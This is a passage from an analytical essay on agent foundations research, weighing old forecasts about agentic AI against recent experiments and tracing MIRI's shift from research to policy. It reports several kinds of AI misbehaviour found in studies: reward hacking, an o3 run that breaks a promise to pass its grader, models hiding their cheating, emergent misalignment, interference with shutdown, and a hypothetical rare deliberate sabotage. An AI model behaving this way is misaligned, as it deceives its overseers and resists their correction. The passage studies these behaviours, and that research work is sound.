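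This model needs no memory or planning. A developmental biologist would describe the slime mold as many small parts that each pursue local goals, and a cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent. According to Hallgren, the control model predicts well in stable conditions, while the biologist's model does better when the slime mold faces something new. He compares this to how physicists describe a gas by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure, depending on what they want to know.

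Hallgren is probably right that people use "agent" for several different modeling strategies. That doesn't make the choice between them arbitrary. Each model of the slime mold makes predictions that can turn out wrong, and which model predicts best in a given situation depends on how the slime mold behaves. Likewise, whether a language model will disable its off switch doesn't depend on whether people choose to call it an agent.

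If agency is a choice of model, there may be no single definition for agent foundations to discover. Altair would then be looking for something that doesn't exist, at least if Altair expects one definition to cover balls, bottle caps and AI. But nobody has shown that a single definition is impossible, and the disagreement over thermostats could also mean that researchers haven't found the right one yet. Researchers can use the definitions they have without settling the matter.

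Kenton and colleagues give two examples of useful results from a partial definition. In one, some researchers had proposed making a recommendation system safe by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. This was supposed to remove the system's reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues noticed that people usually build such a model from past clicks, so users' reactions to recommendations affect its predictions, and through them what the system learns to recommend. The system could therefore still be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

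Their other example is a common design for reinforcement learning, in which one part, the critic, predicts rewards and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. Treating only the critic as an agent leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Their method identifies both parts as agents. They also accept a simpler description of the whole system as one agent, which gives the right answer too, so a system can have more than one correct description.

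Partial definitions become dangerous when someone switches between them in an argument. Suppose someone shows that a model scores close to 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure, calls it goal-directed, and concludes that it will resist being switched off. The score shows only that the model uses its abilities on the task in its prompt. The conclusion follows only if the model has a goal that extends beyond the task and gives little weight to its operators' wishes, and carefully stacking blocks in a test is little evidence of such a goal.

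Kenton and colleagues' definition is probably the most relevant of these to shutdown, because it concerns what a system would do if its actions had different consequences. Researchers could tell a model that disabling its off switch will work, then that it won't, and see whether its behavior changes. But the test works only if the model believes them, and a capable model might not.

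## How the forecasts compare with the models that were built

Many of the forecasts that researchers derived from definitions are at least ten years old, and the forecasters had no AI to test them on. Companies have since built models that write software, carry out long tasks and reason in words about how someone will grade them, so a comparison is now possible. But most of the forecasts concern superintelligence, and each depends on conditions that today's models may not meet.

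### Flawed rewards

Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use machines that act too fast to interfere with once started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made this a research problem called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. This forecast is the easiest to check because reward hacking doesn't require superintelligence.

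The forecast that models would exploit flaws in their rewards has come true. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes four games whose rewards each had a loophole. One game rewarded a stand-in for the real aim, and another let the model grade its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, although nobody had told them to.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that commercial models do this too. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 looked for the program that graded them in up to a third of runs on some tests. Some models have also hidden what they did.

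The forecast deserves credit, but making it didn't require a theory of agents, because managers have long known that people game their targets. Thorstad also doubts that such mistakes would grow into catastrophic ones.

Arguments from definitions also led to different predictions. In 2007, Omohundro predicted that advanced AI would guard against what he called counterfeit utility. A robot that wants to win at chess has a reason to keep its scoreboard accurate, because a falsely recorded win gains it nothing, while a robot that wants a high number on the scoreboard has a reason to tamper with it. Both conclusions follow from the same definition of an agent. A forecaster can't tell which one applies to a model without knowing what training made it value.

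### Whether models come to seek reward

A model that exploits a loophole may have learned one trick, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Researchers disagreed about which to expect. In 2022, Turner rejected the common view that a system trained with rewards will try to get reward. The same year, Ajeya Cotra argued that powerful models trained by ordinary methods, without specific countermeasures, would learn to do whatever scored well, even when they knew their developers wanted something else.

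Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well either, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test and do what it predicts the tester hopes to see.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by changing what the model believes. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks about a world in which, for instance, OpenAI's grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks:

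gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

A large positive gap means the model's style follows the grader's preferences. Both copies read about the grader and the users, so the model can't simply be guessing that users like that style too.

The researchers first tried the method on three models, trained one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every test. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the model rather than the method, partly because the model they started from already favored the grader.

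They then applied the method to four stages of a single o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the early stage to the late one. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The model's choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

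One test of honesty used two copies of a model. Each had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
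|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader wants. It doesn't show how the public release of o3 would behave, because the tested versions had no safety training. Nor does it show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds further possibilities, such as a model that wants to be deployed regardless of its reward, and treats it as far from certain that any of these motives will arise.

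The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) didn't find it when repeating the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. o3's training may have been longer or more varied, but one failed replication on a different model can't show which difference matters.

It seems that training with rewards can produce a model that seeks them, as Cotra argued, but doesn't do so automatically, as Turner argued. Neither argument included a way to calculate when it would happen.

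### Predicting what training will favor

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues from four organizations, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

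An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each time a strategy succeeds in training, its weight in the model doubles. A trick that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.01, and seeking reward, which works everywhere, starts at 0.000001. Training lasts long enough for 20 doublings in total.

With one environment, both strategies double 20 times, so the trick stays 10,000 times as heavy. With 20 environments, each trick doubles only once, while seeking reward still doubles 20 times:

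weight of each trick = 0.01 × 2 = 0.02

weight of seeking reward = 0.000001 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05

Seeking reward now has about 50 times the weight of any single trick, though it began as by far the rarest strategy. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a more careful toy model, also concludes that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at the start.

Researchers fixed the agent that ran past the coin by making its training more varied, which ruled out "go right". But varied training can't rule out seeking reward, because seeking reward succeeds in every environment where the grader works. Variety should also favor "do what the developers intend", since that is a general strategy too. The calculation doesn't establish which of the two a model will learn.

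Another theory of this kind has already made numerical predictions about real training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics. It predicts how a behavior will change during reinforcement learning from how common the behavior is beforehand and how much the reward favors it. For the reward itself, the rule is

speed at which reward rises = a learning constant × the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task

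The spread is the standard deviation of the reward. If a model succeeds in half its attempts and the reward is 1 or 0, the spread is 0.5. If the model succeeds in 1% of them, the spread is about 0.1, so the model improves a fifth as fast. If it never succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce. The developers set the rule's constant from a single run, and the rule's predictions for 318 runs then had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

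These theories draw conclusions from general principles, as the rationalist style does. But they use measurable quantities, and a training run can prove them wrong within weeks.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that makes any outcome its owner describes more probable. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from it. The building explodes and throws her far away. The device has no values of its own and uses only the description, so anything the owner leaves out has no effect on what it does. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

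Language models handle this sort of case easily, interpreting a request to get someone's mother out of a fire as a request to get her out alive. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that people at MIRI should therefore become more optimistic. He took their older work to mean that they had expected it to be very hard to obtain a usable function that ranks outcomes roughly as humans do. GPT-4 seemed to provide one, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible verdict. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had predicted a superintelligence would fail to understand people, or that alignment was solved.

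Yudkowsky replied that making an AI care about human values is different from making it understand them, and that MIRI had always meant the first. Earlier writing partly supports him. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses an AI that pursues human happiness in some horrible way. Bostrom writes that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," but it goes ahead anyway because its goal is the one its programmers wrote down.

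So GPT-4's good judgment doesn't refute the central forecast, which allowed for it. Barnett still has a point about timing. If an AI understood human values only once it was superintelligent, developers couldn't use that understanding to train it safely. Developers now have systems that judge ordinary situations well without being superintelligent, and they can use those judgments as part of the reward for other models, an advantage missing from the older arguments.

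How big an advantage this is depends on how accurate the judge remains when a capable system searches for plans that the judge will rate highly. Such a search can find even very rare misjudgments that asking GPT-4 about burning buildings would not reveal.

The o3 experiment bears on Yudkowsky's distinction. In one published run, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and an honest refusal would fail them, so it would make the promise and break it. The researchers chose this run for its clarity, so it isn't typical of all the runs. But it shows a model that had the relevant information about what its developers wanted and acted against their wishes.

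There is also evidence that training can improve models' behavior as well as their knowledge. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. The resulting models improved on over 80% of the more than 50 benchmarks tested. This is encouraging, though a model that had merely learned what graders like would also do well on many benchmarks. Running the planted-belief test on these models would help to distinguish that possibility from a real change in their traits.

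### A result that the arguments did not foresee

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for code, writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The trained model gave badly misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived people. The original GPT-4o almost never did this.

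In another experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same code didn't have this effect. This suggests the effect arose because the model learned something from what the bad code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

The arguments from definitions gave no reason to expect this. Instrumental convergence concerns what an agent will do to reach its goals, and a model gains nothing by telling a stranger that humans should be slaves. The orthogonality thesis allows any combination of skills and goals, so it can't explain why these particular ones went together. Yudkowsky said at the time that he "wouldn't have called this outcome". He thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good traits were becoming linked, so that training might strengthen them together. Jagadeesh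 and colleagues later tested that idea by rewarding good behavior.

Later work complicates the finding. Researchers at Anthropic trained models in programming environments that the company actually uses and let them learn to cheat. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of november 2025*, a research digest, the models developed other kinds of misaligned behavior exactly when they began to cheat. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The cheating then implies less about what sort of assistant the model is, much as insecure code implied less when it was written for a security class.

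But when the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models, they reliably learned to cheat, and the broader misalignment was much less consistent. The post also describes models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone without becoming egregiously misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the effect broad yet uneven, since a model can answer some questions terribly and others normally. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly by looking at its internal activity before the narrow training. That training therefore seems to draw on associations the model already had.

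Those associations come from text, some of which is about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the text about AI in a model's initial training data affects whether the model behaves well, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. Training data includes forecasts of dangerous AI. If such a forecast comes true, it may therefore have helped cause the behavior it predicted, or the model may be reproducing a familiar story for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's argument.

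### Self-preservation

The best-known forecast is Omohundro's 2007 claim that a sufficiently advanced system with a goal will try to preserve itself unless its designers explicitly counteract that tendency.

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models, including o3, sometimes interfered with a shutdown in staged tests. The models may have behaved as Omohundro expected, since being switched off would have kept them from finishing their tasks, or they may have been trying to follow ambiguous instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they examined stopped interfering when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. That result favors the second explanation for those models, because an agent that cared only about its task would have ignored the clearer instruction too. But Omohundro expected the drive to avoid shutdown to appear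 only if it was not explicitly counteracted, and telling a model to accept shutdown is one way of counteracting it.

The experiment by Migliarini and colleagues, in which models judged whether a newer system should replace them, also had mixed results. Most of the models often favored whichever side they were playing, as one might expect from the forecast. But general ability didn't explain the differences between models. Since the argument behind the forecast applies to sufficiently advanced systems of any design, one would expect at least some connection between ability and this bias. A model may also favor its own side because it learned from stories about AI that machines do so.

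When researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time. This inconsistency is hard to describe as either wanting to survive or not caring.

### Whether smarter models are more coherent

The answers about disconnection come from a study of another forecast. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected capable AI to look more and more like an expected utility maximizer. In 2023, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a nearly opposite "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent beings act less as if they had a single goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested this theory on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026).

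They split a model's errors into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a robot should stop 100 centimeters from a door.

| Where it stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
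| At 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| At 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The robot that always stops at 110 acts as if it had the wrong goal, while the one that sometimes stops at 90 and sometimes at 110 seems to have the right goal but to be bad at reaching it. A misaligned superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky describes would resemble the first robot.

Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

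Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question, and those with longer reasoning were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy general knowledge questions but somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point (lower bias) than at reaching it reliably (lower variance).

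Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is evidence against the idea that models become single-minded simply by getting better, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, for several reasons.

Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If an older model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a newer one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 even though the newer model's results vary far less. The study covers models from 2025, and the length of the tasks that models can finish has grown quickly since then.

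A rare but deliberate failure would also look like incoherence. If a model does its job in 99 runs out of 100 and sabotages it in the other, and sabotage counts as an error of 1, then

bias² = 0.01² = 0.0001

variance = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

error-incoherence = 0.0099 / 0.01 = 0.99

The measure would class this model as almost pure mess, even if it had chosen the moment with care.

Hägele and colleagues point out another limit of their study. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Wiener warned about this kind of mistake, and the o3 experiment suggests that it is not rare.

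Finally, "coherence" means something different in the coherence theorems. They concern agents that pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started, whereas this study measures whether a model gets the same result twice. An agent whose preferences don't rank the egg against the album could take the egg one day and the album the next without losing anything by its own standards. So the study tests what people expected because of the theorems more than it tests the theorems themselves.

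### How to score a conditional forecast

A forecast about superintelligence says nothing definite about weaker systems, so evidence from them counts only as far as the forecaster expected to see something in them. Suppose a forecaster who expects superintelligent AI to seek power gives a 50% chance that current models already show signs of it, and a skeptic gives 20%. Someone who starts out undecided between the two should update like this:

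odds for the forecaster if the signs appear = 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, or about 71%

odds for the forecaster if they don't = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, or about 38%

Suppose the forecaster gives only a 5% chance of early signs, and the skeptic 2%. If the signs appear, the odds again rise to 2.5. If they don't, the odds fall only to 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97. Someone who expects the danger to stay hidden until late can therefore gain much from current evidence but lose little. This expectation is legitimate, because such a danger is possible, but years of good behavior would barely affect the forecast. If a forecaster gives no probabilities, readers can't do this calculation, and both camps can claim afterwards that almost any result supports them.

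Experimenters have a similar problem. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo has made such tests its second priority and now mainly studies how trends in training shape behavior.

It helps if people say in advance what would change their minds. Some have done so, with varying precision:

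| Who | What they have said would count |
|---|---|
| Soares | A technical understanding of intelligence, or an AI that passes certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the levels |
| Altair | Nothing yet, but a finished theory of agents should make testable predictions |
| McGrath | If dangerous systems were close and nobody knew how to solve the known problems, he would favor more theory |
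| Hägele and colleagues | No result that would make them give up the accident picture, though they expect it to fail where developers reward the wrong thing |
| Højmark and colleagues | If reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, later stages of training should follow the grader more |

Only Højmark and colleagues named a result they could check immediately. Soares's answer comes closest to testing a forecast about superintelligence, but he doesn't specify the levels an AI would have to pass, so nobody can tell whether one already has.

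The prediction about varied training could provide a better test. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on a few environments and the other on many, and then plant opposite beliefs about the grader in each. Regardless of one's views on superintelligence, it would count against the theory if the copy with more varied training didn't follow the grader more than the other copy did.

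## How deconfusion research fared as a program

Deconfusion research produces concepts and theorems more than forecasts, so nobody can check it against the models that companies have built. But its history shows what it produced, who used the results, and how long its funders and leaders thought it was worth continuing.

### Outside assessments

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, assessed the part of MIRI's research that tries to describe from first principles how an ideal agent should reason and decide. He had trouble finding a clear argument for it. The best he could write was that advanced AI will have a huge impact and may become impossible to correct, so developers who lack a satisfying account of how it reasons will probably make mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic.

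Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that the research would help. He tentatively gave a 25% chance that such a theory would apply to real advanced systems. Few AI researchers championed the work, which he counted as further evidence against it. He thought a mature theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he took the alternatives into account.

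Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal AI had helped anyone fix or design a real one. The best-known description, AIXI, combines a perfect predictor with a perfect planner and would need unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but he thought MIRI's argument needed much stronger support than that.

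Soares replied that small early choices can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security flaws because of it. He also pointed to basic theory that engineers later found useful, such as Claude Shannon's information theory. These examples show that theory can matter in practice, but they can't show that MIRI's theory would.

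Dewey didn't consider the lack of advocates decisive. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. According to MIRI, *The Journal of Philosophy* later accepted a paper on the subject by Soares and Ben Levinstein, which modestly supports his view. He also wanted some of the research to continue, because he thought few others would fund it and a 10% chance of helping with such a large problem was worth paying for. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million.

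Dewey was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Companies later trained their models largely on human writing and human ratings. But the o3 experiment suggests that a model trained with rewards can learn to satisfy its grader against its developers' wishes, so this approach hasn't solved the problem. Nobody can check his 10% estimate directly, because he assumed a mature theory of agents and none exists.

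Part of Dewey's difficulty was that people defended the research for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four of them:

| Case for the research | What the research would deliver | Who has argued for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that helps with safety | Wei Dai, about decision theory | It might speed up AI development too |
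| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which alignment is hopeless | Soares, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI | Other research also clarifies concepts, and a rough theory may not help in practice |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build a safe agent from scratch | Demski, who thinks such a theory is possible | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | John Wentworth | The same, and the theory must also cover systems nobody understands |

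Precise specification and prediction are easy to confuse. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict an advanced AI x well enough to trust their predictions:

precise specification: P(x) is true for at least one x

prediction: P(x) is true for every x

A theory that met only the first condition would be useful only if developers agreed to build the kind of AI it describes. Researchers would need the much harder result to say anything about a neural network that a company trained without regard to the theory. Wentworth wants a theory like statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behavior of a large collection of particles even when calculating it from the basic laws would be impractical.

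Rohin Shah objects that MIRI's theories will never be precise enough to build on. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it still works after people have built at least two more levels of theory or engineering on it. They suggest economics as an example, to the extent that economists have derived theories of markets from individual preferences, and inflation and recessions from those theories. An imprecise theory can help with the question at hand, as a good analogy does, but it misleads anyone who reasons several steps beyond it. If Shah is right, a theory of ideal agents could be illuminating without helping someone who is training a language model.

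The four cases for this research could also fail in different ways. MIRI could clarify important concepts even if it never finds an exact theory. But everyone who argues for more than incidental utility also holds that people can't align smarter-than-human AI without this research. That claim is much harder to show than the claim that the research is useful.

### MIRI's private research

MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption, which the orthogonality thesis denies, was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, including the rationality community, and in 2013 it shifted its focus to agent foundations.

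In 2017 MIRI added a second research program, which soon became its largest. The researchers wanted to replace gradient descent with another general method of optimization whose workings people could understand from the start. They wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. The program therefore involved a good deal of experiment, though not on the neural networks that other researchers were studying.

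Outsiders know little more than that, because in 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One of several reasons Nate Soares gave for the policy was that a clearer understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's findings would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the rounding error could be. It makes computing safer, and nobody could use it to make computing faster. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning.

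He also thought secrecy made the researchers more productive. Some had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they said they thought more freely in closed rooms where everyone had agreed not to share anything. He saw little point in explaining half-formed ideas to a wide audience when the researchers could spend that time developing them.

Soares expected this to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get outside criticism, work with others and show donors what their money had bought. He thought faster progress would more than make up for these drawbacks.

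He also wrote in 2018 that none of the people involved expected the research to die soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he reported that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. It had moved too slowly for the time they thought was left. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

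The secrecy makes this failure hard to learn from. Other researchers might have helped Soares work out which explanation was right, but they had nothing to examine. The danger that justified the policy looks smaller in hindsight. AI advanced mainly through larger neural networks trained by gradient descent, and Soares had recognized in 2018 that MIRI's ideas were unlikely to affect AI capabilities if deep learning was already close to producing general AI. He kept the policy because he wasn't willing to rely on that. The precaution was reasonable when he adopted it, but it seems to have had real drawbacks and no visible benefit.

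A MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of the organization's 2025 fundraiser, said the research push had produced "(essentially) nothing" but still called it the right bet. The employee thought the agent foundations team had been a clear success, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

Donors can't easily check either judgment. One asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for recent years. The employee answered that MIRI wants the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one in detail, and that people who want to buy a specific, measurable product should give it less money. According to MIRI (2025), its annual spending from 2019 to 2024 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. The total for the six years must therefore lie between

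5 × 5.4 + 7.7 = $34.7 million

and

5 × 7.7 + 5.4 = $43.9 million

That covers everything MIRI did, including administration and outreach, so it doesn't show what deconfusion alone cost.

### The turn to policy

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the staff expected. MIRI's leaders now had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and slightly more hope that governments would stop the AI race. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll that fall, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

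One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI announced that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly doubtful that this kind of work would yield significant results in time. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial services, but decided to part ways. That August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for just over a month, and that the decision process and the search for grants had taken much of his research time that year. He set up a page where readers could pay for his work directly.

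By late 2025, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. Its best-known recent work is the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

MIRI dropped the search for an alternative to gradient descent because the work had gone badly. It dropped agent foundations mainly because its leaders expected to run out of time, which isn't evidence that the ideas were wrong. But one of the original arguments for the program was that a few people could clear up the main confusions before AI became dangerous. The program's founders no longer believe this, though they had more reason than most people to want it to be true.

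### Where the research went

Agent foundations research continued without MIRI in smaller groups. The LessWrong index *Agent foundations* lists a fellowship called Dovetail that Altair helps run, conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, and AIXI Labs, a new organization that announced itself in July 2026. It also lists three papers on predicting sequences that Vanessa Kosoy posted between April and September 2026.

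Kosoy had earlier developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, while MIRI was still funding such work. The theory addresses one of the difficulties an agent faces when it is smaller than its world. Ordinary probability theory gives a reasoner good guarantees when the truth is among its hypotheses, but a real reasoner's hypotheses may not include the truth. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported in mid-2024 that researchers were extending infra-Bayesianism and hoped for money from ARIA, a British government research agency.

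The best count of activity comes from Arb Research, whose *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links by research agenda. These are some of its totals for the year:

| Agenda | Papers and posts |
|---|---|
| Attacking current models to find failures | 57 |
| Breaking a network's activity into recognizable features | 44 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 22 |
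| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds learn the same concepts) | 10 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 6 |
| ARC's work on explaining networks | 5 |

The nine theoretical agendas have 65 entries in total, only slightly more than attacks on current models have alone. The reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and used only public information, and a count can't show which work was important. The list also has errors, and the research company AE Studio complained that the section on its work gave three real links invented titles, apparently written by a language model. Still, flaws in the count are unlikely to explain a gap this wide, and theory is now a small part of the field that MIRI helped to start.

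### What experimenters adopted

Other researchers took up the problems MIRI posed much more than its solutions. Corrigibility is the clearest example. *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by Soares and colleagues, set out the problem of building an agent that accepts being switched off. DeepMind's research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), cited the paper in a list of problems that anyone aligning an agent must solve. The agenda says that agents typically have an incentive either to switch themselves off or to stop others from doing so. The agent in the off-switch example had the same problem once it got utility for being off.

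DeepMind's researchers could take over this problem without a theory of embedded agency, and others tried to solve it without one. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) proposes a safety layer with an input that lets people change the agent's goals or force it to switch off. The paper calls the embedded agency agenda "highly speculative" because it would make a practical problem easier by first solving long-standing conceptual puzzles. In theory, the safety layer works instead by making the agent indifferent to whether people change its goals, even though it is fully certain of them. The paper likens this indifference to the blindness of a bureaucrat.

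Mesa-optimization has a similar history. Hubinger, who worked at MIRI in 2020, and his coauthors introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. The word gave people a way to ask whether a network has goals of its own. Engineers now use it to state their assumptions. For instance, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "assume no mesaoptimisers" among the assumptions behind research on steering a model by changing its internal activity.

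Deconfusion research made a real contribution by naming assumptions, because an unnamed assumption is hard to test. The planted-belief experiments by Højmark and colleagues also depended on making a distinction explicit, between a model that shares its developers' goals and one whose goal is to score well. But the experiments did not require a theorem about ideal agents.

The formal results have stayed mostly among theorists. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that machine learning researchers had no more use for functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, than for logical induction. The quantilizer, which limits how hard an AI optimizes, belongs to an agenda with only four entries in Arb's count for 2025. Perhaps the closest connection between theory and trained systems is the work by Cullen and colleagues, whose gridworld agents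 have a gap in their preferences about how long they run. That idea came from philosophers' work on incomplete preferences, and partly from criticism of the coherence arguments MIRI had relied on.

The evidence supports the incidental utility case well. It gives some support to the deconfusion case, because researchers reason more clearly with these terms than without them, but they have also made progress on alignment without resolving the main confusions about agency. No results yet support the precise specification or prediction cases.

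### How the community judges its work

Most of these ideas first appeared on blogs and forums. Readers vote on LessWrong posts, and a yearly review picks about fifty older ones for the site to feature. Under recent posts, the site's operators explain that they hope the review judges lasting value better than the votes do, and that prediction markets on its outcome might give writers better incentives.

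One reason Soares gave for not relying on journals and conferences was that no AI venue accepts papers whose main result is that the writers are a little less confused about something than they used to be. A good clarification also tends to sound obvious once stated, which makes it look like a poor result. He admitted that his own academic papers explained poorly what he had been confused about.

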